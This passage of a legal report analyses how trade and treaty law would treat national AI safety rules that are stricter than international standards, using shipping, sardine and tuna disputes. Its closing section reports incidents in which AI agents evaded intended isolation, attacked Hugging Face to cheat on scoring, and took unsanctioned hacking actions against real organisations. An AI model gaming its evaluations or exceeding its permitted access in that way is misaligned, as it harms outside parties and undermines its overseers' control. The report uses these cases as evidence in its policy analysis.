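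The new rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). But *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told members that the outline was "not agreed text". The committee will meet again on 8 April and from 11 to 14 October 2027, and a session to adopt the measure could follow the October meeting. The Maritime Executive also cites a Financial Times report that an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the effort.

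### Whether an IMO measure should replace the EU charge

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners worldwide, wants any IMO measures, once in force, to replace unilateral carbon charges such as the EU's, so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions. European shipowners want the EU to withdraw its measures once the IMO adopts an agreement, according to Clean Shipping International's *ECSA says ETS revisions fail to support clean technologies* (2026).

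EU law requires only a review if the IMO adopts a global market-based measure. Under Article 3gg, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3gg Reporting and review* (2023), the European Commission must report on the measure within 18 months of its adoption and before it starts to operate. The Commission has to examine the measure's ambition in light of the Paris climate agreement, its environmental integrity compared with the EU's own rules, and how it would fit with those rules. It may then propose changes that avoid "any significant double burden". In July 2026 the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) suggested that the EU might need a mechanism to prevent double payments while preserving the price signal for ships calling at EU ports.

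Suppose the EU charge is €250 per tonne of fuel on a fully covered voyage, and an IMO measure costs the same ship €100 per tonne.

| Arrangement | Paid under the IMO measure | Paid to the EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO measure replaces the EU charge | €100 | €0 | €100 |
| EU deducts the IMO payment | €100 | €150 | €250 |
| Both charges apply in full | €100 | €250 | €350 |

The IMO price would be a ceiling for the EU in the first row and a floor in the second. A deduction would address the complaint about paying twice and seems close to what the Commission has in mind, but it would not satisfy owners who want the same rules in every port. The law of the sea provisions on ports do not require the EU to choose the first row, so whether the price becomes a ceiling or a floor depends on what the IMO measure and EU law eventually provide.

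Shipowners reasonably argue that if the EU promised to withdraw its charge, countries whose ships now pay it would have more reason to accept a global one. But an unconditional promise would also give those countries a reason to make the global measure as weak as possible, since even a token price would free their ships from the European one. The December outline makes that risk hard to dismiss. Governments may also be reluctant to give up the EU system's revenue from shipping, which European shipowners say is expected to total about €90 billion between 2030 and 2040.

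Aviation gives some idea of how the EU might decide. The EU has limited its emissions charge mainly to flights within Europe, while the UN's aviation agency runs a global scheme under which airlines offset some of their emissions. The European Commission concluded in 2026 that governments had not strengthened the scheme and that the participating states accounted for less than 70% of emissions from international flights. It therefore proposed that from 2029 the EU charge also cover departing flights that land within 5,000 kilometres of the centre of the EU. If a review in 2032 finds that the global scheme works well, the charge would go back to covering fewer flights. The EU thus accepts the international measure as a substitute for its own only if the EU itself judges it good enough.

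EU lawmakers may have to decide how to treat a global shipping measure before they know what it contains. The European Parliament and national governments could agree on the new EU law in the first half of 2027, according to the marine fuel news service ENGINE, but the IMO is unlikely to adopt anything before October.

### The developer's home state and the state of use

The same international text can set a minimum for the rules of the state that licenses something and a limit on the rules of the state where it arrives. In shipping, whether the limit applies also depends on why the ship is there. Country D has little power over a tanker that is only passing through, but considerable power over one that is coming to unload.

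In AI, the developer's home state would correspond to the flag state, and the state of use, where people use the model, would correspond to a coastal or port state. A treaty modelled on Article 211(2) would let the home state demand more testing than the international standard. If the treaty also copied Article 21(2), a state of use could not refuse a model that met the standard. Because only a few countries are home to frontier developers, the standard would then be a ceiling for most of the world. If a state of use had the powers of a port state instead, it could set its own conditions for companies that want to sell there, within the limits of trade law. That would suit a large market like the EU better than a small country that developers can ignore. The shipping argument for a ceiling is fairly weak for a model's filters and monitoring, because a developer can change them for one country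 much more easily than a shipowner can rebuild a hull. It is stronger for rules about training, because one country's rule would affect users everywhere. Even the powers of a port state would not protect Country D from someone abroad who uses a model to attack its computer networks, because the developer may never have sought to do business there.

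## How World Trade Organization rules would treat an AI safety standard

A country that sets its own safety conditions for AI systems may have to defend them under the WTO's treaties. For AI built into a product, an international standard would be a conditional ceiling, but probably one that is easier to exceed than a Codex standard, because the complaining country would have to prove that the standard is good enough. For AI that people use over the internet, an international standard would have much less legal effect.

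### Why the food safety treaty would not apply

The SPS Agreement covers rules that protect against additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, and against pests and diseases that animals, plants or goods may carry. Few AI rules have that purpose. A rule on how meat inspectors may use AI to detect salmonella might qualify. A rule that developers must test whether a model can help someone make a virus probably would not, because the model itself carries no disease.

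The TBT Agreement, which covers rules for goods outside the SPS Agreement, does not require the kind of risk assessment that the EU lacked in *EC–Hormones*, so a government with strict AI rules would not need one. It does list scientific and technical information among the things to consider in assessing a risk. The SPS Agreement names Codex as a body whose standards count, but the TBT Agreement has no such list. A country that relies on an AI standard would therefore first have to show that the right kind of body adopted it.

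### Article 2.4 step by step

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement is the provision that could turn an AI standard into a ceiling. A panel applying it has four questions to answer:

1. Is the national rule a technical regulation?
2. Does a relevant international standard exist, or is one about to be finished?
3. Did the government use the standard as a basis for its rule?
4. If not, would the standard be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the government's legitimate objectives?

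A technical regulation is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or the way companies make it. A rule that a household robot must refuse to help with poisons is about the product, but a rule that the robot's developer must protect whistleblowers is about the company and probably falls outside the definition. The EU's AI Act has both kinds of rules. Sekine writes in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow human oversight, and requires their providers to have a quality management system.

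Governments have already disagreed over what counts as a technical regulation. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann 2025) describes a Russian requirement that sellers pre-install Russian software on certain devices. Russia said this was not a technical regulation, and the United States replied that installed software is a characteristic of the product.

A standard is relevant if it bears on the same subject as the national rule, which limits the effect of today's AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, may be relevant to a rule on management systems, but it has little to do with a limit on a model's capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had mostly worked on AI in general and not on frontier safety. But Article 2.4 also covers standards whose completion is imminent,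 so a government can't avoid it by passing a law shortly before a committee finishes the standard.

### *EC–Sardines*: what "as a basis" means and who must prove what

The main case on the last two questions is about tinned fish. A 1989 EU regulation let companies sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard covered both fish and 19 other species. It reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but let companies sell the others as "X sardines", where X could be a country, an area or the name of the species. The name "Peruvian sardines" therefore met the Codex standard but was illegal in the EU. The dispute was about names, not health, so it fell under the TBT Agreement even though the standard came from Codex.

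In *EC–Sardines* (WTO Appellate Body, *European Communities*, 2002), the EU argued that it had used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation because both reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. It said a "rational relationship" between the two was enough. The Appellate Body required a "very strong and very close relationship". A government must take account of every part of the standard that concerns the subject of its rule, and the rule must at least not contradict the standard. The EU regulation contradicted the Codex standard by prohibiting a name that the standard allowed.

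The judges declined to say how close the relationship between a national rule and an international standard must be when the two do not contradict each other. The case leaves room for a strict country to argue that a rule that keeps everything in the standard and adds further requirements is still based on it.

The EU did better on the burden of proof. The panel had required the EU to show that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, on the grounds that a government knows its own objectives best. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this, following its reasoning in the hormone case. It held that Peru had to prove the standard was both effective, meaning capable of achieving the EU's objectives, and appropriate, meaning suitable for them. A complaining country can learn a rule's objectives by asking, because Article 2.5 requires a government to explain a rule that may significantly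 affect trade.

Peru met this burden and won. The EU's objectives were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and its defence assumed that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states. Placing the burden of proof on the complainant does little to help a government whose rule depends on a factual claim it can't support.

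The EU also lost its argument that Article 2.4 did not apply to a regulation older than the WTO. By the same reasoning, an AI law that is safe from challenge today could become open to challenge when a standards body finishes a relevant standard, although the judges did not have to consider that situation.

### *US–Tuna II*: a standard from a closed club does not count

In the eastern tropical Pacific, some crews catch tuna by chasing and encircling dolphins that swim with the fish. The United States did not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. The regional Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program set a more lenient standard, allowing the label if no dolphins died in the catch. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rule on that standard.

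The panel agreed that this was a relevant international standard and that the United States had not used it. Mexico still lost the Article 2.4 claim because it had not shown that the standard would achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. In May 2012 the WTO Appellate Body went further and ruled that the regional standard was not an international standard, because the organization behind it was not open to all WTO members. New countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them.

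The United States had no duty under Article 2.4 to use the standard because of the closed membership. It lost the dispute on a separate point, discrimination under Article 2.1. Some accounts of the case get the Article 2.4 result backwards. Maidana-Eletti, for example, writes in *International Food Standards and WTO Law* that the closed membership led to a violation.

A standards body counts as international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, without discrimination and at every stage of a standard's development. If countries join by invitation, the body must automatically invite any country that asks. It must also have recognised activities in standardisation, though a single standard can be enough. It helps if the body follows the six principles that WTO members adopted in 2000, which include transparency, impartiality and attention to the concerns of developing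 countries. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Tuna* (2012) noted that the judges had relaxed some requirements for a standards body while looking more closely at the quality of its standards. This closer scrutiny is reasonable because a country may have to justify departing from a standard it had no part in writing.

### Three possible sources of an AI standard

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC (SC 42) would probably pass the openness test. National standards bodies send delegations, each with an equal vote. The committee had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more (da Fonseca Azevedo 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). One possible objection is that ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards. An international standard is usually defined as one available to the public, though the judges in *US–Tuna II* left open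 whether this is a legal requirement. A standard that anyone can buy would probably count as available to the public.

A UN body would probably pass the test as well. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, had published more than 100 AI standards by 2024, according to da Fonseca Azevedo. Critics say its procedures are too weak to keep out political proposals, but a body can be open and still write poor standards. A very literal reading of the test could disqualify both the ITU and ISO, because Taiwan is a WTO member but belongs to neither the UN nor ISO. A panel would probably look for a way to avoid that result, since it would rule out almost every major standards body.

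A closed network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, would not count as an international standards body under WTO rules because its membership would not be open to all WTO members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that the institutes of the ten countries and the EU that backed the 2024 Seoul Declaration could set standards for themselves. The paper rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and considers it well suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models. It rates SC 42 low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group of the United States, China and perhaps other countries would rate medium on speed and legitimacy, but it would fail the WTO's membership requirement too.

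The standards most likely to keep up with frontier AI may therefore have no special status under the TBT Agreement. That would help a strict country in one way, because nobody could use the network's threshold as a ceiling under Article 2.4. But the network's own members would not get the presumption in Article 2.5 for regulations that copied the threshold.

The institutes could try to solve this by drafting a standard among themselves and taking it to ISO and IEC for adoption. The process would look open if all delegations could amend the draft, but if the committee only voted yes or no on a finished text, an excluded country could argue that the early stages had been closed. ISO also usually revises its standards only every five years, so a threshold adopted this way could soon be out of date. A country could then argue that the standard had become ineffective.

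### Necessity, and the benefit of conforming

Even without an international standard, Article 2.2 prohibits a strict technical regulation from restricting trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. The article lists national security and human health and safety as legitimate objectives but allows others. Country D would therefore still be subject to trade law if AI standards were kept vague or did not exist.

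As with food safety rules, the complaining country has to make its case first, usually by proposing a less restrictive alternative that works as well. In *US–Tuna II*, Mexico proposed that the United States allow the regional label alongside its own. The panel thought this would protect dolphins equally well. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because the proposal would let more tuna caught in ways that harm dolphins carry a dolphin-safe label. The American rule protected dolphins only partly, but the judges did not hold that against it under Article 2.2. They compared what the rule actually achieved with what the alternative would achieve.

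AI regulators' tests will never catch every dangerous model, but an imperfect rule is still lawful under Article 2.2 if the proposed alternative would catch fewer.

A country that matches the international standard is in a safer position because Article 2.5 of the WTO's TBT Agreement gives a favorable presumption to regulations "in accordance with relevant international standards". Using a standard as a basis is not enough. If the standard is 5, a rule of 9 does not get the presumption, even if it builds on the standard. The stricter rule can still be lawful, but a country that challenges it has no presumption to overcome.

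### When AI is a good and when it is a service

The TBT Agreement covers goods, but much AI reaches users in other ways. Sekine concludes that AI can be traded as a good or a service, depending on how it is supplied.

| How the AI reaches the user | Likely treaty | Legal effect of an international standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a device, such as a robot or a car | TBT Agreement | The state must use it as a basis unless it is ineffective or inappropriate |
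| As a model that the user downloads | Unsettled | Depends on which treaty applies |
| Over the internet, from the developer's servers | GATS | A panel may take it into account, but the state has no general duty to use it |

A downloaded model is the hardest case to classify as a good or a service. The same problem arose with music, which can be sold on a disc or as a file. Sekine gives the example of navigation software that uses AI, which drivers can get as a phone app or in a dedicated device. The EU has supported applying the GATS, the WTO agreement on services, to digital content even where a company could also supply it as a physical product. One could argue instead that a model file is closer to a good, because the buyer keeps a copy and can run it without the seller. WTO members have not settled the question.

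A developer may use all three routes for the same model, and a rule on releasing the model would affect all of them. A complaining country could bring claims under more than one treaty, because WTO judges accepted in a 1997 dispute over bananas that a single measure can fall under both goods and services rules.

Governments have become less inclined to argue that a measure falls outside the TBT Agreement. South Korea once answered a complaint about a standard for mobile internet software by saying that the standard concerned services, and China said that complaints about data transfers were outside the agreement. Lachmann finds few such objections and no recent ones. The EU did not object on this ground when China raised concerns about the AI Act.

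### What the services treaty requires

Many GATS rules apply only to services that a country has listed in a schedule and promised to open to foreign suppliers. Most schedules date from the 1990s and do not mention AI models. A panel would have to decide whether to classify an online assistant as a computer service or as the kind of service it helps people with, such as accounting or medicine.

If a country has made a commitment, Article XVI limits its power to restrict the number of suppliers. Sekine thinks the AI Act could conflict with this article where it bans an AI service. In 2005, WTO judges ruling on American gambling laws treated a complete ban on online supply as a quota of zero, which supports his reading for prohibited uses of AI. A rule that admits every model that passes a test is less like a quota.

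Article VI, which covers licensing, qualifications and technical standards for services, is more important for testing rules. Sekine reports that negotiators have defined technical standards as rules on the characteristics of a service or how it is supplied, and he thinks the AI Act's human oversight requirement would qualify. Article VI:4, quoted in Roy's *Services Domestic Regulation*, requires WTO members to develop rules so that such requirements are "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service". Until those rules exist, Article VI:5 applies the same criteria, but a complaining country must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when the regulating country made its commitment.

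That last condition usually protects regulators, because governments in the 1990s could expect each other to license doctors and engineers. It offers little protection for AI rules, because hardly anyone in 1994 expected a government to test software for its ability to help build biological weapons.

International standards play a minor role here. When judging a country's compliance with Article VI:5, a panel must take account of the international standards that the country applies, if they come from bodies open to all WTO members. A country that follows such a standard can therefore cite it in its defence. The treaty does not require a country that goes further to base its rule on the standard. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* reports that 70 members have since agreed on common rules for licensing and technical standards in services, but these rules deal mainly with good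 regulatory practice, such as clear procedures.

If an AI rule conflicts with the GATS, the government may rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or life and health, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy, fraud and safety. Sekine considers "necessary" the biggest hurdle. A panel weighs the importance of the government's aim, how much the rule contributes to it, and how much the rule restricts trade, and then compares the rule with less restrictive alternatives. The government has to prove this defence, whereas under Article 2.4 the complaining country has to prove its claim. If the complaining country shows a violation, a strict rule for AI services can therefore be harder to defend than the same rule for AI in devices.

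The security exception is narrower and fits routine peacetime testing poorly. It covers action during a war "or other emergency in international relations", which a 2019 panel took to mean something like armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. The panel did not consider political or economic differences between countries enough. A later panel suggested that an emergency need not involve defence or military interests, but its report was never adopted and so has little authority. The exception also covers services that supply a military establishment, as well as duties under the UN Charter, which a government could invoke if the Security Council ordered countries to control certain models.

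For AI in goods, Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective, and a government can rely on it without an emergency. According to Lachmann, India once claimed that its telecommunications rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security, and the United States replied that the agreement expressly covers that objective. A security purpose helps to justify a technical regulation but does not exempt it from the agreement.

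### A worked case: independent tests before release

Suppose SC 42 adopts a standard that requires developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to keep a record of the results. Country D also requires an independent laboratory to repeat the tests and its own regulator to approve the model before anyone can release it there. A developer in Country C sells a household robot that runs on its model and offers the same model as an online assistant. The developer has done its own tests and does not want to wait for D's approval. Country C complains to the WTO.

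The robot is a good, so the TBT Agreement applies to it. D's limit on what the model may be able to do is a technical regulation. The laboratory tests and the approval check whether the model stays within that limit. Under the treaty, these checks are conformity assessment, which is regulated mainly in Article 5. C would probably challenge both the limit and the checks.

The standard is relevant because it comes from an open body and concerns the same subject. Whether D used it as a basis depends on the standard's wording. If the standard says only that developers must test their models, D can keep that requirement, add a second test and argue that its rule does not contradict the standard. But if the standard says that a developer may release a model once the developer's own tests are satisfactory, D forbids what the standard allows, as the EU did with Peruvian sardines, and C wins this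 step.

C then has to prove that self-testing is effective and appropriate for D's objectives. C might show that developers know their models best, that their tests find the same dangers as independent ones, and that no approved model has caused serious harm. D would reply that developers facing a launch date have a reason to test less strictly, and that D's objective is assurance that doesn't depend on the developer's word. If a panel accepts this objective as stated, self-testing can hardly achieve it. C would object that D has only restated its rule as an objective.

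The law does not clearly settle that disagreement. The panel in *US–Tuna II* measured the regional standard against the level of protection the United States had chosen, an approach that favours D. The Appellate Body never reviewed this point because it had already found that the regional standard did not qualify as international. In *EC–Sardines*, it said that a country may depart from a standard that is ineffective for achieving the country's objectives, but it also accepted the panel's examination of whether the facts behind those objectives were true. Evidence that self-testing misses dangers would therefore help D, although the treaty does not require a formal risk assessment.

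Article 2.2 covers D's capability limit. Article 5 sets a similar test for the laboratory and approval requirements, which must not be stricter than necessary to give D adequate confidence in the product. C could suggest that D inspect the developer's records or repeat only a sample of the tests, but either would probably give D less assurance. C could also suggest that D accept results from a laboratory in C, which is harder to reject if that laboratory is competent and independent.

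Article 5.4 also requires governments to base their conformity assessment on international guides where these exist, unless the guides are inappropriate for reasons such as national security or human safety. D could rely on either reason, but would have to explain it if C asked. As da Fonseca Azevedo notes, the presumption in Article 2.5 does not extend to conformity assessment, so a country that copied the standard's self-testing would get no presumption for that procedure.

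The online assistant falls under the GATS. C would first have to find a commitment in D's schedule that covers the assistant. If C finds one, it would argue that a delay of several months is more burdensome than necessary, and D would rely on the general exceptions for public order and the protection of life. The SC 42 standard would matter mainly as evidence that a less restrictive method exists.

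D's chances depend more on the details of its rule than on the decision to be strict.

| Detail | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Any qualified laboratory, including foreign ones | Only laboratories in D |
| Models covered | All models above a stated level of capability | Mostly foreign models, with exemptions for local developers |
| Approval | A deadline, and reasons for any refusal | No deadline and no reasons |
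| Developer's own tests | D uses the results and checks them | D ignores them |
| Updates to an approved model | New tests only if its capabilities may have changed | A complete new approval for every change |

The United States failed on the second row in *US–Tuna II* because it was strict about one fishing method in one part of the ocean and less careful about dangers to dolphins elsewhere. A country that demands independent tests of foreign models but trusts its own developers would have the same problem, whatever the international standard requires.

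D would probably win if it made the better choice in each row and presented some evidence of the limits of self-testing. It would be most at risk of losing if the standard expressly treated self-testing as sufficient and the panel refused to let D define its objective as independent assurance.

### What governments do in practice

Few such disputes reach a ruling. Governments more often raise a "specific trade concern", questioning or criticising another country's measure at a meeting of the WTO's TBT Committee. The other government can respond, but the committee does not rule on who is right.

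Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products in the committee up to summer 2025. The first dates from 2000, and governments have raised 25 since 2020. The committee had recorded 886 concerns of all kinds by late 2025. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one of the digital concerns. China had to answer 19 of them, the EU 16 and the United States 3. Smaller developing countries hardly took part, so the exchanges are little evidence of how those countries would cope with pressure to weaken an AI rule.

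Formal disputes are even rarer. Of 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, 11 led to findings under it, and governments had also discussed all 11 measures as trade concerns. A losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, so an exporter's government may not think it worth going beyond a complaint in the committee.

China used the committee to challenge the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. It initially raised eight points, including a request for a narrower definition of AI systems. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China later dropped the request, and the final law kept a broad definition. Lachmann concludes that the EU was willing to explain its law but not to let China influence it. The United States and others have had no more success with China's Cybersecurity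 Law, which they raised 26 times between 2017 and November 2025.

On this record, trade law has put little visible pressure on large powers to weaken their digital rules. The figures would not include cases where a government dropped a strict proposal before publishing it because it expected complaints. They also come mostly from years when few international AI standards existed. A complaint that the AI Act's definition is too broad is easier to dismiss than a complaint that it contradicts a standard the EU helped to write.

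### AI clauses in trade agreements

Some countries have gone beyond WTO law by covering AI in separate trade agreements. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted five with specific AI provisions in 2024. The first was the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Its members must "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI and to consider internationally recognised principles in doing so. This provision requires members to try, and it includes no test of whether a stricter rule is necessary.

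The trade agreement between Britain and New Zealand goes somewhat further. According to Sekine, it recognises the importance of approaches to new technology that take account of industry-led standards. Unlike the TBT Agreement, this clause is not limited to standards from bodies open to all WTO members. A developer could therefore cite it in support of an industry standard that the TBT Agreement would not count, though the wording is probably too weak to make that standard a ceiling.

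The EU has mostly kept AI out of its trade agreements and relied on broad clauses that preserve its right to regulate. Its 2024 agreement with Japan on data flows is a partial exception. The main text stops either side from requiring its approval before a company sends data to the other's territory. A footnote adds that both may require certification or conformity assessment of AI before companies sell or use it in their territory, provided the requirement serves cybersecurity or enforces laws consistent with the rest of the agreement. Sekine regards the footnote as merely confirming powers both sides already had. It would still be useful to Country D, because it records the two sides' agreement that a government may check an AI system before release.

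## Treaty clauses that protect stricter national rules, and the evidence they demand

An AI treaty can settle in one sentence whether a country with stricter rules must justify them. The main treaties on labour and the ozone layer require no justification, while the main treaty on the spread of disease requires scientific grounds. Neither kind of clause would by itself protect a strict AI rule from a complaint under trade law. A country that had to justify a ban on certain AI models scientifically would get less support from the 2026 evidence than the headlines suggest, because the best-documented incidents happened with safeguards switched off.

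### Clauses that ask for no reasons

The broadest savings clause is in the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions. Under Article 19(8), quoted in the guide *What are the international instruments of the ILO?*, no ILO convention affects "any law, award, custom or agreement which ensures more favourable conditions" for workers. Because the clause is in the constitution, it applies to every ILO convention without being renegotiated.

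A government that relies on Article 19(8) need not explain why it wants better conditions, but somebody may have to decide which rule is more favourable. That can be hard to judge. For example, a limit on overtime gives workers more rest but reduces pay for some of them. AI rules would raise the same difficulty, because a ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would keep the model from criminals but also from independent researchers who look for its flaws.

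The ozone treaty avoids most of this difficulty because it sets quantities. Under Article 2(11) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), "Parties may take more stringent measures than those required". Industrialised countries had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals, to 25% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, apart from essential uses. A country that consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1986 could consume 250 tonnes in 1994, but could also choose zero without giving a reason. The clause was already in the original 1987 text, as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989).

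Strict countries can also try to raise the floor. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them.

The protocol was adopted under an older framework treaty, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), whose savings clause is more limited. Article 2(3) preserves each country's right to adopt additional measures "in accordance with international law", and Article 2(4) says that countries should apply the article on the basis of scientific and technical considerations. Article 2(11) of the protocol contains neither condition. The reference to international law matters because the protocol counts imports as consumption, so a country that sets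 stricter limits will often have to restrict trade.

### A clause that asks for reasons

WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) let a country go beyond the WHO's recommendations, for example by closing its border to travellers from a place with an outbreak. Under Article 43, the country must:

1. respond to a specific public health risk or an international health emergency;
2. base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO advice;
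3. choose a measure that is no more restrictive or intrusive than reasonably available alternatives that protect people as well;
4. inform the WHO within 48 hours, with its reasons, if the measure significantly interferes with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or causing a delay of more than 24 hours;
5. review the measure within three months.

Article 43 allows a country to rely on "available information", including from international organisations, if the scientific evidence is insufficient. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement has a similar fallback, but Article 43 makes it part of the ordinary test.

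Enforcement is mild. The WHO may ask a country to reconsider a stricter measure, but it cannot authorise trade sanctions. An affected country may ask for consultations, which aim to clarify the science and find a solution both sides accept. Under Article 43 as amended in June 2024, the WHO's director-general may facilitate these consultations. Phelan and Gostin (2025) call the 2024 amendments the most significant reform of the regulations since governments rewrote them after the SARS outbreak.

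The test also leaves much open to interpretation. Fifteen years after the regulations were adopted, a group of international lawyers published a consensus statement on which additional measures Article 43 allows (Habibi et al., 2020).

### Clauses that leave no freedom

The health regulations put much stricter limits on the paperwork a country can demand. Under Article 35, a country generally may not require health documents from travellers beyond those in the regulations or WHO recommendations. Under Article 36, it may not refuse a traveller entry because of a disease if the traveller has a valid vaccination certificate for it, unless the authorities have verifiable indications that the vaccination didn't work.

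An AI treaty could treat model certificates the same way. Country D could then refuse a certified model only if it had evidence that the tests had missed a danger in that particular model, not just general doubts about the tests.

A uniform rule would remove even that exception. Under the EU's 2011 directive on consumer rights, for example, member states may not keep or introduce diverging rules, "including more or less stringent provisions", unless the directive provides otherwise.

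### Why a savings clause does not switch off a trade treaty

Suppose an AI treaty copies the wording of the Montreal Protocol, and country D bans some models that the treaty's standard permits. Country C, where the developers are based, has no case under the AI treaty. But it can still complain under the TBT Agreement or the GATS, because a clause about what the AI treaty requires does not change D's obligations under a trade treaty.

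The general rules on conflicting treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties help D only a little. If C and D are parties to both treaties and the two cover the same subject, the later treaty prevails where they are incompatible. D would first have to show that the treaties are incompatible. On a narrow view of conflict, a permission to be stricter never conflicts with a trade obligation, because D can comply with both treaties by not using the permission. Lawyers disagree about this view. If C has not joined the AI treaty, the trade treaty alone governs relations between C and D.

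The EU ran into this last problem in *EC–Biotech*, a WTO dispute over genetically modified crops decided in 2006. The EU cited the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty whose savings clause allows more protective rules if they respect a country's other international obligations. The WTO panel ruled that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because not all WTO members were parties. None of the three countries that brought the case had ratified it. An AI treaty that the United States and China had not joined would have the same weakness against them, and they are the two countries most likely to complain on behalf of developers.

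Negotiators have some ways to reduce the problem. One is a priority clause. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 gave precedence to the Montreal Protocol and some other environmental treaties, but only to the "specific trade obligations" in them. A country that restricted imports because the protocol required it could rely on this. A country that used Article 2(11) to go further had a weaker argument, since the protocol allowed its stricter rule but did not oblige it to adopt one. A clause for AI would have to cover permissions too. It might read:

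> Between the parties, this treaty prevails over the trade agreements listed in the annex, including where it permits but does not require a stricter national rule. No party may challenge such a rule under those agreements.

The second sentence is there because a WTO panel might not apply the first. In a 2015 dispute between Peru and Guatemala, the Appellate Body indicated that governments that want to change WTO rules among themselves should use the WTO's procedures for doing so. WTO judges have also said they will not lightly assume a government has given up its right to complain, so the promise not to complain has to be explicit.

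Only a change within the WTO would protect D from countries outside the AI treaty. In 2003 WTO members granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. A waiver needs the support of at least three quarters of members, and in practice they seek consensus. A government that opposes the AI treaty would have little reason to support a waiver for it.

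### Could a country show a specific risk?

Suppose the international standard lets a developer release any model that passes agreed tests, but D bans the release of all models that can break into computer networks without human help. If the AI treaty, or a trade treaty that applied to AI, required a scientific justification, D would need evidence about those models. If D relied on evidence about the dangers of AI in general, it could lose for the same reason the EU lost with its evidence about hormones in general.

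D's most dramatic evidence would be the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

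D could show from this that the danger is real and that no human has to order such an attack. But C would point out that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. METR thought the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this. The exercises were also unusual. Their designers estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way, which gave the agents a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

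A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is more specific in that it concerns a single named model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs (about 21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off.

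Anthropic also found four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. After a first search missed one of the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. C could cite this search as evidence that such behaviour is rare, but it doesn't give a useful rate because most of the records probably come from settings where the model couldn't have attacked anybody.

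| Evidence | Models | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mostly an internal research model, some GPT-5.6 Sol | Off for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK government test | Claude Mythos 5 | Off |
| Four incidents found by Anthropic | Several Claude models | Off |

None of this evidence measures what a released model does with its safeguards on. For models that people use through the developer's own servers, this gap is much like the EU's lack of studies of meat. D would also struggle to meet any requirement to choose the least restrictive measure, because C could propose that D require the classifiers instead of banning the models.

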